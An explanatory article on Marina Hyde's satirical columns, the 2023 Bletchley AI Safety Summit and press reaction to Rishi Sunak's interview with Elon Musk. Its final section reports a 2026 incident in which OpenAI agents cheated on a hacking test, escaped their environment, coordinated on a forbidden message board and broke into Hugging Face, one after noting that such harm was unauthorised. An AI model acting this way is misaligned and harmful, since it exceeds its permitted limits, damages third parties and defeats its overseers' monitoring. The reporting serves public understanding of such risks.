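# Marina Hyde's satire of AI hype and the Sunak–Musk conversation

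## Marina Hyde, her columns and the 2023 AI Safety Summit

Marina Hyde is an English journalist who wrote satirical columns for the Guardian, a British daily newspaper, from 2000 until October 2026. She also co-hosts *The Rest Is Entertainment*, a podcast about the entertainment business. Her columns were mostly about politics, celebrity and sport, and in her last years at the paper she also wrote about artificial intelligence and the hype around it. Hype here means promises or warnings about AI's power that go beyond the evidence and serve the people who make them. Many promises and warnings accompanied the AI Safety Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on the risks of advanced AI that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

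### Career

Hyde got into newspapers by accident. After university she temped as a secretary, mostly in finance, until her agency offered her a short stint answering phones on the showbiz desk of the Sun, a tabloid. She told Turvill (2022), in *Marina Hyde on the art of writing a column*, that she would never have had the confidence to train as a journalist. She stayed on at the Sun doing picture research and odd jobs, and in 2000 joined the Guardian as a reporter on its diary, a column of short, gossipy items about public figures. In the Irish Times' *People like football and movies and pop music* (2022), she recalls that she and her diary colleagues would ring a Conservative MP, tell him that a zoo had found a chimp that could communicate, ask whether he would sit an intelligence test against it, and transcribe the call.

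She then got her own columns, first on sport and then on celebrity, under the title Lost in Showbiz. She took longer to find a voice for politics. She told the Irish Times that it came during the Brexit years, when she stopped trying to be worthy and noticed that cabinet ministers had begun to behave like pop stars. Penguin Random House's author biography, *Marina Hyde*, lists three columns a week, one each on sport, celebrity and politics. She won the comment prize at the British Journalism Awards three years running, and in 2020 became the first woman to win Sports Journalist of the Year in the 43-year history of the British Sports Journalism Awards.

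She also wrote for the HBO comedies *Avenue 5* and *The Franchise*. HBO dropped *The Franchise*, which is about the making of superhero films, after one season. In November 2023, the month of the summit, she and the author Richard Osman started the podcast *The Rest Is Entertainment*, where they have since also discussed AI.

Her final Guardian column came out on 2 October 2026. The Irish Times also ran it, as *Marina Hyde's last Guardian column* (2026), under a headline that gave readers 24 hours to complain before her inbox self-destructed. Ten days later, Tobitt (2026) reported in *Marina Hyde launches 'Always On' personal media brand backed by Goalhanger* that she was starting a joint venture with Goalhanger, which produces the podcast. Always On consists of columns on Substack, a YouTube show and social media posts, and the podcast continues alongside it. In Goalhanger's press release,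 *Marina Hyde's 'Always On' becomes the first creator-led media venture* (2026), co-founder Jack Davenport praised her ability to "skewer the absurdity of a tech bro". The quote is promotional, but it suggests that her backers saw her mockery of the technology industry as part of what they could sell.

### What a satirical column does

A news reporter has to establish what happened and who said so. A policy analyst asks whether a measure will achieve its makers' aims and what drawbacks it will have. A satirical columnist mostly takes the facts from reporters and looks for what is ridiculous in them, and may exaggerate, invent dialogue and leave out whatever spoils the joke.

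Hyde has described her version of this several times. She told the Irish Times that she thinks by noticing resemblances, so a football match reminds her of last week in the House of Commons, and that she thinks people who hate politics will accept it when it is presented through something they like. She puts the jokes at the top and "a little serious bit at the bottom". Working out why a joke fits its target is also how she finds her argument. She told Tobitt (2019), in *Guardian columnist Marina Hyde*, that she sometimes realises what her point is only after the joke has come to her. Sometimes she needs no joke, because a plain statement of what happened is the funniest paragraph in the piece. Her example was Boris Johnson, then prime minister, hiding in a fridge.

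Hyde doesn't claim that her satire achieves much. She told the Irish Times that Jonathan Swift's satire *A Modest Proposal* changed "absolutely nothing", and she expects her own columns only to comfort people. She also admitted to Turvill that when a writer gets the tone right, readers may not notice that the writer has nothing to say, and that this is true of loads of her columns. Even allowing for self-deprecation, her admission is a useful warning that a column can be very funny about a politician and tell the reader next to nothing about the policy.

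Framing is the choice of what a story or column treats as the central issue, such as danger, money or political vanity, and the summit could be framed in very different ways. A week before it opened, Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, assessed it for the Institute for Government, a think tank. Gill raised the unflattering explanation that a prime minister with perhaps less than a year left in office wanted a legacy and a distraction from trouble at home. But he also noted that the summit would hardly win votes, concluded that Sunak should "be taken at his word", and went on to consider whether the plan could work. A satirist may stop at the vanity. Nobody expects a comic column to give the other side, so readers who want it have to look elsewhere.

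### Elton John's libel suit

A court has considered how literally readers should take Hyde's jokes. On 5 July 2008 the Guardian's Weekend magazine ran Hyde's spoof "A peek at the diary of Sir Elton John" at the foot of page 16. In it, the singer has just performed "Happy Birthday" for Nelson Mandela at a party held so that white celebrities can be photographed cuddling him. The next night he welcomes the same crowd, most of whom he met ten minutes ago, to his annual White Tie & Tiara ball. He says they would not turn up for anything less than a preposterously lavish evening, so the sponsors blow hundreds of thousands on one, and "once we've subtracted all these costs, the leftovers go to my foundation".

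At the real ball, sponsors covered the costs, and all the money from ticket sales, auction lots and pledges went to the Elton John Aids Foundation, about £10 million in 2008 alone. John sued for libel, arguing that the piece accused him of running the ball knowing that only a small remainder would reach the charity, and of using the evening to meet celebrities or promote himself. He said the piece also made him out to be a liar to anyone who had read the ball's programme, which promised that every penny raised would go to the foundation.

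Both sides accepted that no reasonable reader would think John had written the diary. His barrister conceded that such a reader would recognise an "attempt at humour", but argued that the humour was a way of conveying facts. The High Court judge, Tugendhat (2008), disagreed in *Elton John v Guardian News & Media Ltd*. He classed the false attribution as irony, in which the intended meaning is the opposite of the words, and accepted the Guardian's submission that the passage as a whole was a form of teasing. The deciding factor was the reader's knowledge of how newspapers work. If the Guardian had discovered that a charity ball was using up the charity's money, a reasonable reader would expect an explicit accusation, without jokes, in the news pages rather than in Weekend, which covered topics such as fashion and food.

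Tugendhat ruled only that these words could not carry the meanings John had pleaded, not that jokes are safe from libel law. He left John the chance to plead another meaning, and his preliminary view was that a reader could well take the piece as criticism of how John promoted the ball. According to *Elton John refused leave to appeal*, a note from the media barristers' chambers 5RB, John instead sought to appeal, was refused permission, and dropped the matter.

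The judgment is a decent guide to reading Hyde on any subject, including AI. In the spoof diary, the birthday party, the lavish ball and the guests' pictures in OK! magazine are real, and she meant readers to take them as real. She invented the part about the leftovers. The diary also conveys an opinion she held in earnest, as she told the court in a witness statement that all the money spent on the ball should have gone to the foundation. Readers can check the facts and argue with the opinion, but it makes little sense to fact-check the leftovers.

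Hyde told the Irish Times that there is almost always a way to phrase a joke so that the reader "will understand exactly the same thing" and she stays out of court. If so, some of her jokes do carry factual suggestions, and the reader has to judge which. A joking tone doesn't protect a false claim in a news story, either. In November 2011 the Guardian apologised to the Sun for a front-page article in which Hyde had wrongly alleged that the tabloid had visited the home of a lawyer on the Leveson Inquiry, the public inquiry into press conduct. In the article, she wrote of the Sun "blowing a giant raspberry" at the inquiry.

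### The AI Safety Summit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made the case for the summit at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted a statement in which hundreds of AI experts listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also told people not to lose sleep over it, said he did not want to be alarmist, and noted that some experts think it will never happen. He qualified his claims about the benefits less, saying that AI could help to deliver nuclear fusion, solve world hunger and develop vaccines for cancer.

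Despite the warnings, Sunak proposed no new law. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, because his government favoured innovation on principle and nobody could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand. Britain would learn to test AI models instead. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and he now announced an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. He said that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, and that the country should not rely on them to mark their own homework. But without a law to compel them, those companies could still decide what the government's testers examined. Sunak spoke with some pride of the "privileged access" they had given Britain. Gill thought the restraint reasonable for such a fast-moving technology, though he wondered how Britain could lead the world to a position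 when it had not settled its own.

The summit's agenda was deliberately narrow. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 that included the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which the government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* gives as examples, but a model can stop qualifying when better ones arrive. Officials chose to discuss misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over systems that ought to follow human intentions. They acknowledged misinformation, discrimination and mass automation as risks too, but argued that national governments and existing international bodies, including the OECD and the Council of Europe,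 were already dealing with those.

Many people disliked that division of labour. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, says many civil society groups complained that powerful companies had captured the idea of AI safety and that present harms would be neglected. Kamala Harris, the US vice president, made the argument more diplomatically at the American embassy on the first day, asking whether a faulty algorithm that throws an old person off a healthcare plan is not existential for that person. According to CSIS, most of the civil society organisations in town were not invited to Bletchley and met at the British Library.

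The UK government's guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), only partly supports this. It names 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 from industry. The first group includes the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, both known for their work on bias and other present harms. The list includes no trade unions. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), and they did not agree on which risks should have priority.

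*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and assigns their developers a particularly strong responsibility for safety. It also covers bias, privacy and fairness. *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), a UK government press release from the first day, lists 28 countries and the European Union as backing the declaration. Getting both the United States and China to sign was a diplomatic achievement. The declaration commits its signatories to cooperate, do research and meet again, but it does not require companies to do anything.

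On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met ten developers and went further on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) sets out the resulting plan, under which governments would work with companies to test new models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. The wording is tentative throughout, with governments that "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing. According to the Chair's Summary, several participants expected that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. The new institute had the more concrete task of getting its tests ready for the models due in 2024.

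Sunak had also wanted a scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, but he got a report instead. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, agreed to chair it, with advice from experts whom the participating countries would nominate. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited Bengio's team to summarising existing research on frontier AI, without making policy recommendations. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France a full one a year later. According to the UK government, Bengio's interim report came out in May 2024 and was presented at the Seoul summit, and the full report was presented at the French one. The French summit took place in Paris in February 2025, a few months late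 and renamed the AI Action Summit.

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that the summit's achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". A week later, a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), declared Britain firmly established as a global leader on AI safety. CSIS was more measured but still favourable, concluding that the summit had made a substantive contribution to the governance of AI. In the same commentary, CSIS was less sure about Sunak's other engagement on 2 November, an onstage conversation at Lancaster House in London with Elon Musk, whose company xAI had been among the ten developers at the testing session.

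## Sunak's conversation with Elon Musk and the British press response

Sunak interviewed Musk for about 40 minutes on the evening of 2 November in the long gallery of Lancaster House, a government mansion in central London. Over the next few days, British columnists made fun of a prime minister putting questions to a businessman, and wrote less about AI.

### At Lancaster House

Musk got favourable terms. X, the social network he had bought a year earlier, had exclusive rights to broadcast the event, and other television channels had to use its footage. The New Statesman, whose writer was in the room, reported that the press sat in the back rows on one side and could not ask questions. According to The Spectator Australia's *The banality of Elon’s chat with Rishi* (2023), business people in the audience could. The New Statesman linked the seating to Musk's contempt for journalists, but the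 government had also restricted reporters at Bletchley. The technology news site UKTN (2023) complained of a "very limited chance" to scrutinise the summit's discussions, and said one prominent journalist had compared the controls to those at an event run by the Chinese state.

Sunak had announced the conversation with a video on X in which the "10" on the Downing Street door turned into the X logo. In PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing"*, Tania Duarte, co-founder of the AI literacy charity We and AI, said that she had thought it was a joke. The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit*, a report from the Financial Times, describes a cartoon that Musk posted about Sunak's summit. In it, Britain, the United States, Europe and China warn aloud about AI's risks to humankind while each privately wants to develop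 it first. Musk added the word "Sigh" to the post, which Sunak did not bring up on stage.

The American magazine Skeptic later published a lightly edited transcript of much of the conversation. Sunak opened by telling Musk that, according to Bill Gates, nobody in our time had done more to push the bounds of science and innovation, then asked why Musk had spent a decade urging caution about AI. Musk replied that he had watched OpenAI's models improve from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and extrapolated from that progress. He expected AI to do more good than harm, but compared it to a magic genie and said that stories about people who can have any wish granted don't usually end well. He also thanked Sunak for the summit and predicted that it would go down in history as very important.

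Musk said that most software is no danger to the public, but that "digital super intelligence" might be, and that governments then have a role. He expected Silicon Valley companies that had never dealt with regulators to find them annoying, but thought AI should have a referee, as every sports game does. Sunak asked whether governments could build up expertise fast enough. Musk said that AI's capability was growing at least fivefold a year, without explaining how he measured it, and that governments were not used to such speed. He added that even without firm rules or powers of enforcement, it would be "very powerful" for a government to have insight into the technology and alert the public. Sunak answered that he hoped "we can do better than that", and moved on. The columnists overlooked this exchange, though it was one of the few in which the two men came close to disagreeing about policy.

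They also discussed open-source AI models, which anyone can download and modify. Musk said that these were six to twelve months behind closed models and would eventually approach human-level intelligence, and that he didn't quite know what to do about it. He leaned slightly towards openness because people can at least see what they are getting. But he also called a neural network a "gigantic file of inscrutable numbers", which weakens that argument because nobody can read such a file line by line like an ordinary program. Sunak took this as a reason to give testers access to models during training, before companies release them.

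Sunak then said people asked him about jobs more than anything else, and described AI as a co-pilot that helped workers rather than replacing them. Musk said there would "come a point where no job is needed" because AI would be able to do everything, though people could still work for personal satisfaction. He said there would be a "universal high income" instead of a universal basic income, and that the difficulty would be finding meaning in life. Sunak called this "a nice phrase", but said he believed work gives people meaning. He did not ask who would own the machines or how the income would reach everybody else.

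When Sunak asked what excited him most, Musk named AI tutors and then AI friends. He said a companion that remembered every conversation, and had permission to read everything its user had ever done, would know that person better than anyone else. He thought an AI friend would be great for one of his sons, who has learning disabilities and trouble making friends. Sunak said the answer was surprising and worth reflecting on.

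Musk was gloomier about humanoid robots. He said a robot, unlike a car, might follow its owner anywhere, even up a tree, and he wondered what would happen if a software update made it less friendly. He wanted such machines to have a physical off switch. "You're not selling this," Sunak replied, according to The Week's *When Rishi met Elon*.

The Financial Times report led with the end of jobs, and Bloomberg's *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'* (Seal, 2023) led with the referee comparison. The columnists were more interested in Sunak.

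### The Guardian column of 3 November

The Guardian published an opinion piece about the conversation the next day. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Gill cites the piece when he mentions a suggestion that Sunak might look for work in Silicon Valley after politics. His footnote gives the date and a headline describing the prime minister as "more starry-eyed than a SpaceX telescope", but not the author's name.

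The Guardian piece is left unattributed here because no independent source has been found that credits it to Hyde. She is a reasonable guess, since she wrote about politics for the paper and the joke would suit her, but the headline is poor evidence of authorship because editors often write headlines. Nothing in this section draws on the piece's text. Gill's citation shows that the Guardian ran a piece mocking Sunak's awe of Musk, and suggests that it touched on the job theory, but doesn't show what, if anything, the piece said about AI.

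### What the columnists objected to

Several commentators criticised Sunak's deference to Musk. The New Statesman called the conversation a "fawning, softball interview" and expressed surprise that Sunak, after taking off his jacket, didn't offer to buff Musk's shoes with it. In his Independent column *Excited schoolboy Sunak gushes as mentor Musk warns of humanoid robot catastrophe*, O'Grady (2023) compared Sunak to a head boy who had written to a famous man on the off chance and was stunned when he turned up. A columnist in The New European could not imagine Margaret Thatcher interviewing the chairman of British Airways, and thought Sunak had demeaned his office. The Week also quotes Sky News' Sam Coates, who called it "one of the maddest events I've ever covered".

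The transcript largely supports them. Sunak told Musk that people had criticised him for inviting China to the summit and asked for his thoughts, and Musk replied that it was essential. More seriously, Sunak left factual claims unchallenged. Musk said that he agreed with the vast majority of regulations and disagreed with probably less than one per cent. The New Statesman pointed out that less than a month earlier Musk had posted that regulation was slowly strangling civilisation. An interviewer who wanted Musk's real view of AI rules could have asked him how the two statements fit together.

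The job-seeking theory is weaker. It held that Sunak expected to lose the next election and was using the conversation to seek a job at a technology company, as Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, had gone to work for Meta. People were already saying this the day before the conversation, when an attendee at a fringe event told PoliticsHome that Sunak was "lining himself up with the tech bros". Moore (2023), in *When Rishi met Elon*, published by the Independent before the conversation, invents a dialogue in which Sunak mentions his green card and his Santa Monica penthouse, and learns that the vacancy is in Texas. The joke is a good one, but Moore could not have based it on how Sunak behaved that night.

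Two of the writers who watched the event preferred other explanations. The New Statesman suspected that Sunak was trying to keep the job he had. Musk controlled a large platform and shared Sunak's hostility to "woke" politics, so he might support the Conservatives as a friendly newspaper owner would. The New European's *Sunak’s toadying interview with Elon Musk* rejected the theory that Sunak was after a job in technology, because looking too keen puts employers off and Musk is too erratic to return a favour. It concluded that Sunak simply "desperately wanted to do it". None of the writers had evidence that could decide between these three theories about his private motive. Even a later job in technology would not show that Sunak had been after one that evening.

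Some columnists were bored by the conversation. Gray, who wrote the Spectator's piece on its banality, thought the language was dramatic but the content familiar, because everyone had been having the same conversation all year. He noted that Sunak was enthusiastic about AI tutors, but that neither man asked what would drive people to learn if machines became more intelligent than any human. The New European's writer found it hard to disagree that killer robots should have off switches, and noted that people had been predicting for a century that one technology or another would end work.

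Critics also complained that Musk had set the terms. In *Elon and Rishi's unseemly love-in* (The Spectator Australia, 2023), Lloyd Evans asked why a prime minister was inviting a foreign billionaire to shape British regulation ahead of parliament. Evans wrongly places the event at Bletchley Park, but his question is fair. Gill also wondered whether Downing Street had needed to "yield so much of the framing to Musk" to get the interview, and noted that Musk's remarks about optional work and artificial friends had gone unchallenged.

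Sunak said he wished Britain had more of Silicon Valley's willingness to give up a regular pay cheque and "be comfortable with failure". Labour focused on this remark, which had little to do with AI and nothing to do with Musk's terms. Jonathan Ashworth, a Labour frontbencher, called it out of touch during a cost-of-living crisis. The New European's writer added that few people in Britain were clinging to a salary as conspicuously as Sunak.

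Few of these pieces discuss the risks of AI at any length. The New European's first column includes a paragraph on open-source models that explains, as Musk had, why publishing a neural network does not let outsiders see how it works. Its writer had co-authored a think-tank paper that made the same point. The New Statesman asked where the energy and materials for an age of abundance would come from. Evans doubted that mass automation was coming at all, because Musk's "very smart friend" would only tell people how to make a biscuit, when they want the biscuit itself. That objection is now much less convincing for office work, where AI agents use tools to carry out long tasks themselves.

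The piece most directly concerned with AI risk was Kuszynski (2023), *The AI Safety Summit was undermined by sci-fi catastrophism*, published on the website ConservativeHome. It argued that the summit had neglected real-world concerns in favour of stories about an AI apocalypse, and called the focus on existential risk "a waste of time". Her argument barely relied on the interview, and whether it is right doesn't depend on how Sunak behaved there.

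### How British newspapers cover AI

A handful of columns, most from three publications, can't show how the national press reacted. Researchers have measured British coverage of AI more systematically, but the studies below do not isolate reactions to the summit or the conversation.

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, sorted 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 by theme. The largest group, 248 headlines or 37 per cent, warned of impending danger, and another 26 per cent explained what the technology was. The danger theme appeared in papers of the left, right and centre. It covered job losses as well as annihilation, and a headline can be much more alarming than its article.

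Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied whole articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the summit. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify and classify the negative effects of AI in each article. Their British sample has 2,114 articles from 18 outlets. Of these, 38 per cent reported malicious use, such as fraud and disinformation, and 37 per cent reported social, economic or environmental harm. Only 19 per cent reported failures, limitations or safety problems of the AI systems themselves, a category that includes ordinary unreliability as well as machines pursuing their own goals. An article could fall into several categories. The sample excludes articles with no negative effects and those behind paywalls, and 38 per cent of it comes from the Guardian. Even so, the results suggest that British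 reporting did not focus mainly on the extreme risks that dominated the summit's agenda.

British newspapers had been going to Musk for predictions about AI for years before he spoke with Sunak, though most reporters would have been less obviously thrilled than Sunak was. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises a 2018 study of eight months of reporting in six outlets. Musk appeared in 12 per cent of the articles. A third of all articles relied on industry sources, six times as many as relied on government ones. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, an informal survey of about 200 British newspaper items, found that Musk's name appeared more often from 2015, when papers were quoting his view that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

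### The summit apart from the interview

Several people who disliked the interview thought well of the summit. Gill found the conversation "oddly deferential" but judged that Sunak had achieved his narrow aims. He wrote that two weeks earlier, the testing agreement, the new institute, the scientific report and the promise of further summits would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. He also counted it as a win for Sunak that the main news bulletins had focused on driverless cars and possible cancer cures instead of human obsolescence. Gill was judging the summit against low expectations and the government's own publicity aims, and he added that Britain's influence over AI might already have peaked.

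Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the summit. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he calls the interview a "silly decision" that had given satirists material for years, but the summit "a very good idea" that was very well executed overall. He argues that the alternative was no summit, and supports his case with the history of the internet. Its designers did not plan for people who would abuse it, governments held no Bletchley-style meeting at the time, and the public now suffers cyber attacks as a result.

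Martin was also critical of AI hype. He recalled that governments had once worried, in good faith, about a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while neglecting the software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. He feared that too much talk of extinction could misdirect effort in the same way. He agreed with part of Kuszynski's complaint about the summit's emphasis, but he did not think the whole event had been a waste.

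The Independent column *Sunak risked looking like a doofus* defended even the decision to talk to Musk. It argued that Musk, like China, is a power Britain has to deal with if it wants to lead in technology, whether or not it likes him. An unnamed Conservative MP had made the same comparison to PoliticsHome. This is a decent argument for meeting Musk, but it doesn't explain why the meeting had to be on his platform, with the press silent at the back. The column also said that Musk had returned the favour generously by praising London and the summit, which gives a lot of weight to compliments from Musk when he had just posted the cartoon.

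In University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), a collection of reactions from its academics, the philosopher Carissa Véliz called the interview "not only bizarre" but a mistake, because technology executives have a financial conflict of interest and should have less prominence in discussions of how to regulate them. She was also unimpressed by the summit's declaration, since "agreeing that AI is risky is no progress". Lulu Shi, a lecturer in education, saw the interview as a sign that Britain might lack the will to keep its policies at a distance from the big companies. CSIS called the conversation "a representative conclusion" to the summit because both had pushed long-term risks to the front of the debate.

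The mockery of Sunak's manner is poor evidence against the summit, because his giggling and flattery have no bearing on whether governments should test AI models or whether Bengio's team could summarise the science. By 2026 the institute was still testing advanced models, and Bengio had delivered his reports. That is more than a photo opportunity usually produces, though it does not show that the testing or the reports have made AI safer.

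The complaint that Musk set the terms is stronger, because it also applies to Bletchley. The summit's testing plan was voluntary, and the government needed the companies' cooperation to see their models. That gives a prime minister a practical reason to be agreeable to the companies' owners, apart from any admiration or hope of a job.

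## OpenAI's July 2026 security incident and Hyde's column on it

In July 2026 Hyde wrote about a security incident involving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had been testing how well its AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, could hack. Some of these agents got out of the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### The break-in

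Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company also said it had found no sign of tampering with public models or datasets and had informed law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack as one of the first documented cases of its kind.

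Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had been cheating on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, by looking for the answers. OpenAI had weakened the models' usual refusals to measure the most they could do. Such cheating is common. On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of Sunak's summit plans, reported cheating in all of its own tests of hacking ability.

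Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". OpenAI's longer account a month later, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), makes that hard to believe. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

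The attack was also larger than it first appeared. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), outside investigators found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, and that about 1,200 had exchanged messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have. Most of the tasks they discussed there were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI concluded that the break-in had not improved the agents' scores.

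### Hyde's column

The Guardian ran Hyde's column before the end of July. The headline is a question, "When is an apology not an apology?", with the answer that it is when the apology comes from an AI boss with "an out-of-control chatbot". The only available source for the rest of the column is a short machine-written summary in an online directory of journalists, and such a summary can omit a satirist's jokes or present them as literal claims. None of the wording below is Hyde's, and the arguments are hers only if the summary is accurate.

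OpenAI did not apologise in its statement of 21 July, but it thanked Hugging Face for its "rapid and close collaboration". Hugging Face did apologise to its users for any disruption. The headline may refer to something Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said elsewhere.

According to the summary, Hyde argued that OpenAI's detached management language obscured failures of oversight. OpenAI's statement does read that way. Its title, "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", makes a break-in sound like a partnership. OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated", although the agents had got out of it. It said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when. In August it gave the date as 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

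The August account contains worse admissions. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent with forbidden internet access. The company already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In July it had said only that it needed to strengthen monitoring during internal testing. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI was hiding the rest in July or had not yet found it. The company called its July findings preliminary and published the fuller account five weeks later, after Hyde had written her column. The Express Tribune's *AI reckoning has arrived* (2026), an editorial in a Pakistani newspaper, also raised the question of oversight in the same week as Hyde. It complained that people were debating how the attack could happen instead of how it "could be allowed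 to happen".

Hyde also seems to have objected to the emphasis on how sophisticated the incident was. OpenAI called it "unprecedented" and said that it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Some security specialists were less impressed. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its moves were familiar. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, noted that the agents repeated work they had already finished and took clumsy routes that no human would choose. But the agents also found and used previously unknown flaws, which takes skill. OpenAI's description was therefore partly fair, though it focused on the more flattering part of the story.

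The summary's last main point is that the industry treats serious warnings as temporary wake-up calls. OpenAI's response was more than a passing gesture. It called the incident a "warning shot" and paused one stage of training for its newest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Delays like these are expensive. But in September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. The column may have been unfair about OpenAI's immediate response, but the problem continued after it.

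Hyde apparently also compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic, which had resisted loosening restrictions on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's record on the separate matter of keeping test agents under control was not obviously better. In a test that AISI began on 25 July, agents exceeded the permitted limits in 19 identified events. OpenAI says that two of these involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another lab's models. AISI later published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack during the incident. Alexander Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer.

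### A warning that sells the product

For security teams, a story about a model breaking into a real company is also a product demonstration, because they want models that can hack so they can find their own weaknesses before an attacker does. Companies do not usually advertise by announcing that their products are dangerous. OpenAI ends its July statement by encouraging defenders to apply for access to its models, and says it had already brought Hugging Face into the programme.

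OpenAI issued another such warning in August, saying it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. The warning is alarming, and it also makes an unreleased product sound impressive.

Even if OpenAI gains from such warnings, they could still be true. But if a company would call its model dangerously powerful whether or not it was, its saying so is almost no evidence either way. A listener needs evidence from somebody who would have reported a different result if the model had been weak.

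Hugging Face also had something to gain, because its business includes hosting open models. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It used an open model, GLM-5.2, instead. It then advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines, which is sensible even though it benefits Hugging Face.

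In OpenAI's account, the admission that staff missed signs of trouble in May deserves more trust than the praise for the models' abilities, because only the praise helps to sell the models.

Karl Bode makes the case against the companies more angrily in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*. He lists five ways executives benefit from stories about "rogue AI". The stories make the software look more capable than it is, distance executives from blame and help to justify their companies' valuations. They also draw attention away from what he sees as a campaign against regulation and labour protections, and scare lawmakers into rules that shut out foreign competitors. He puts "accidentally" in quotation marks when he says that OpenAI failed to secure its own hacking software, which hints at a stunt, but he offers no evidence of one.

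Yet Bode also calls the attack the first fully autonomous AI hack and an important milestone. The five motives he gives may explain why OpenAI described the attack as it did, but they don't establish what the agents were able to do, and he largely agrees with the company about that. He is more persuasive about responsibility. OpenAI chose to run the test without its usual safeguards, as the company acknowledges, and readers can easily miss that choice when a headline is about escaped machines.

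Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, objects to the phrase "going rogue". Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, quotes him as saying that such language "makes the challenge of control much harder than it already is". Ahmed adds that it suits the technology companies, because people who see the agents as autonomous will hold humans less responsible. In October, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) advised journalists on how to avoid hyping the supposed humanity of machines.

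Seth's objection doesn't support the view that the danger is invented, because he assumes that control is difficult. He also said, about a case involving Anthropic, that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That would be wrong about the Hugging Face incident, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to leave the test, and some of them noted that they had gone beyond their task. Oli Buckley, a Loughborough University professor whom Bode quotes, describes the incident better. He says people gave the models an objective and an environment that rewarded successful hacking, and the models pursued the objective further than their operators had expected. This description leaves OpenAI responsible without disputing its account of what the agents did.

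### Independent evidence

Hugging Face's disclosure is good evidence that the attack happened, because the company published it before anyone had connected OpenAI with the attack. The evidence about the agents' behaviour is less independent. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI had requested the review and that it covered only 7 to 13 July. The review therefore left out the signs that OpenAI missed in May.

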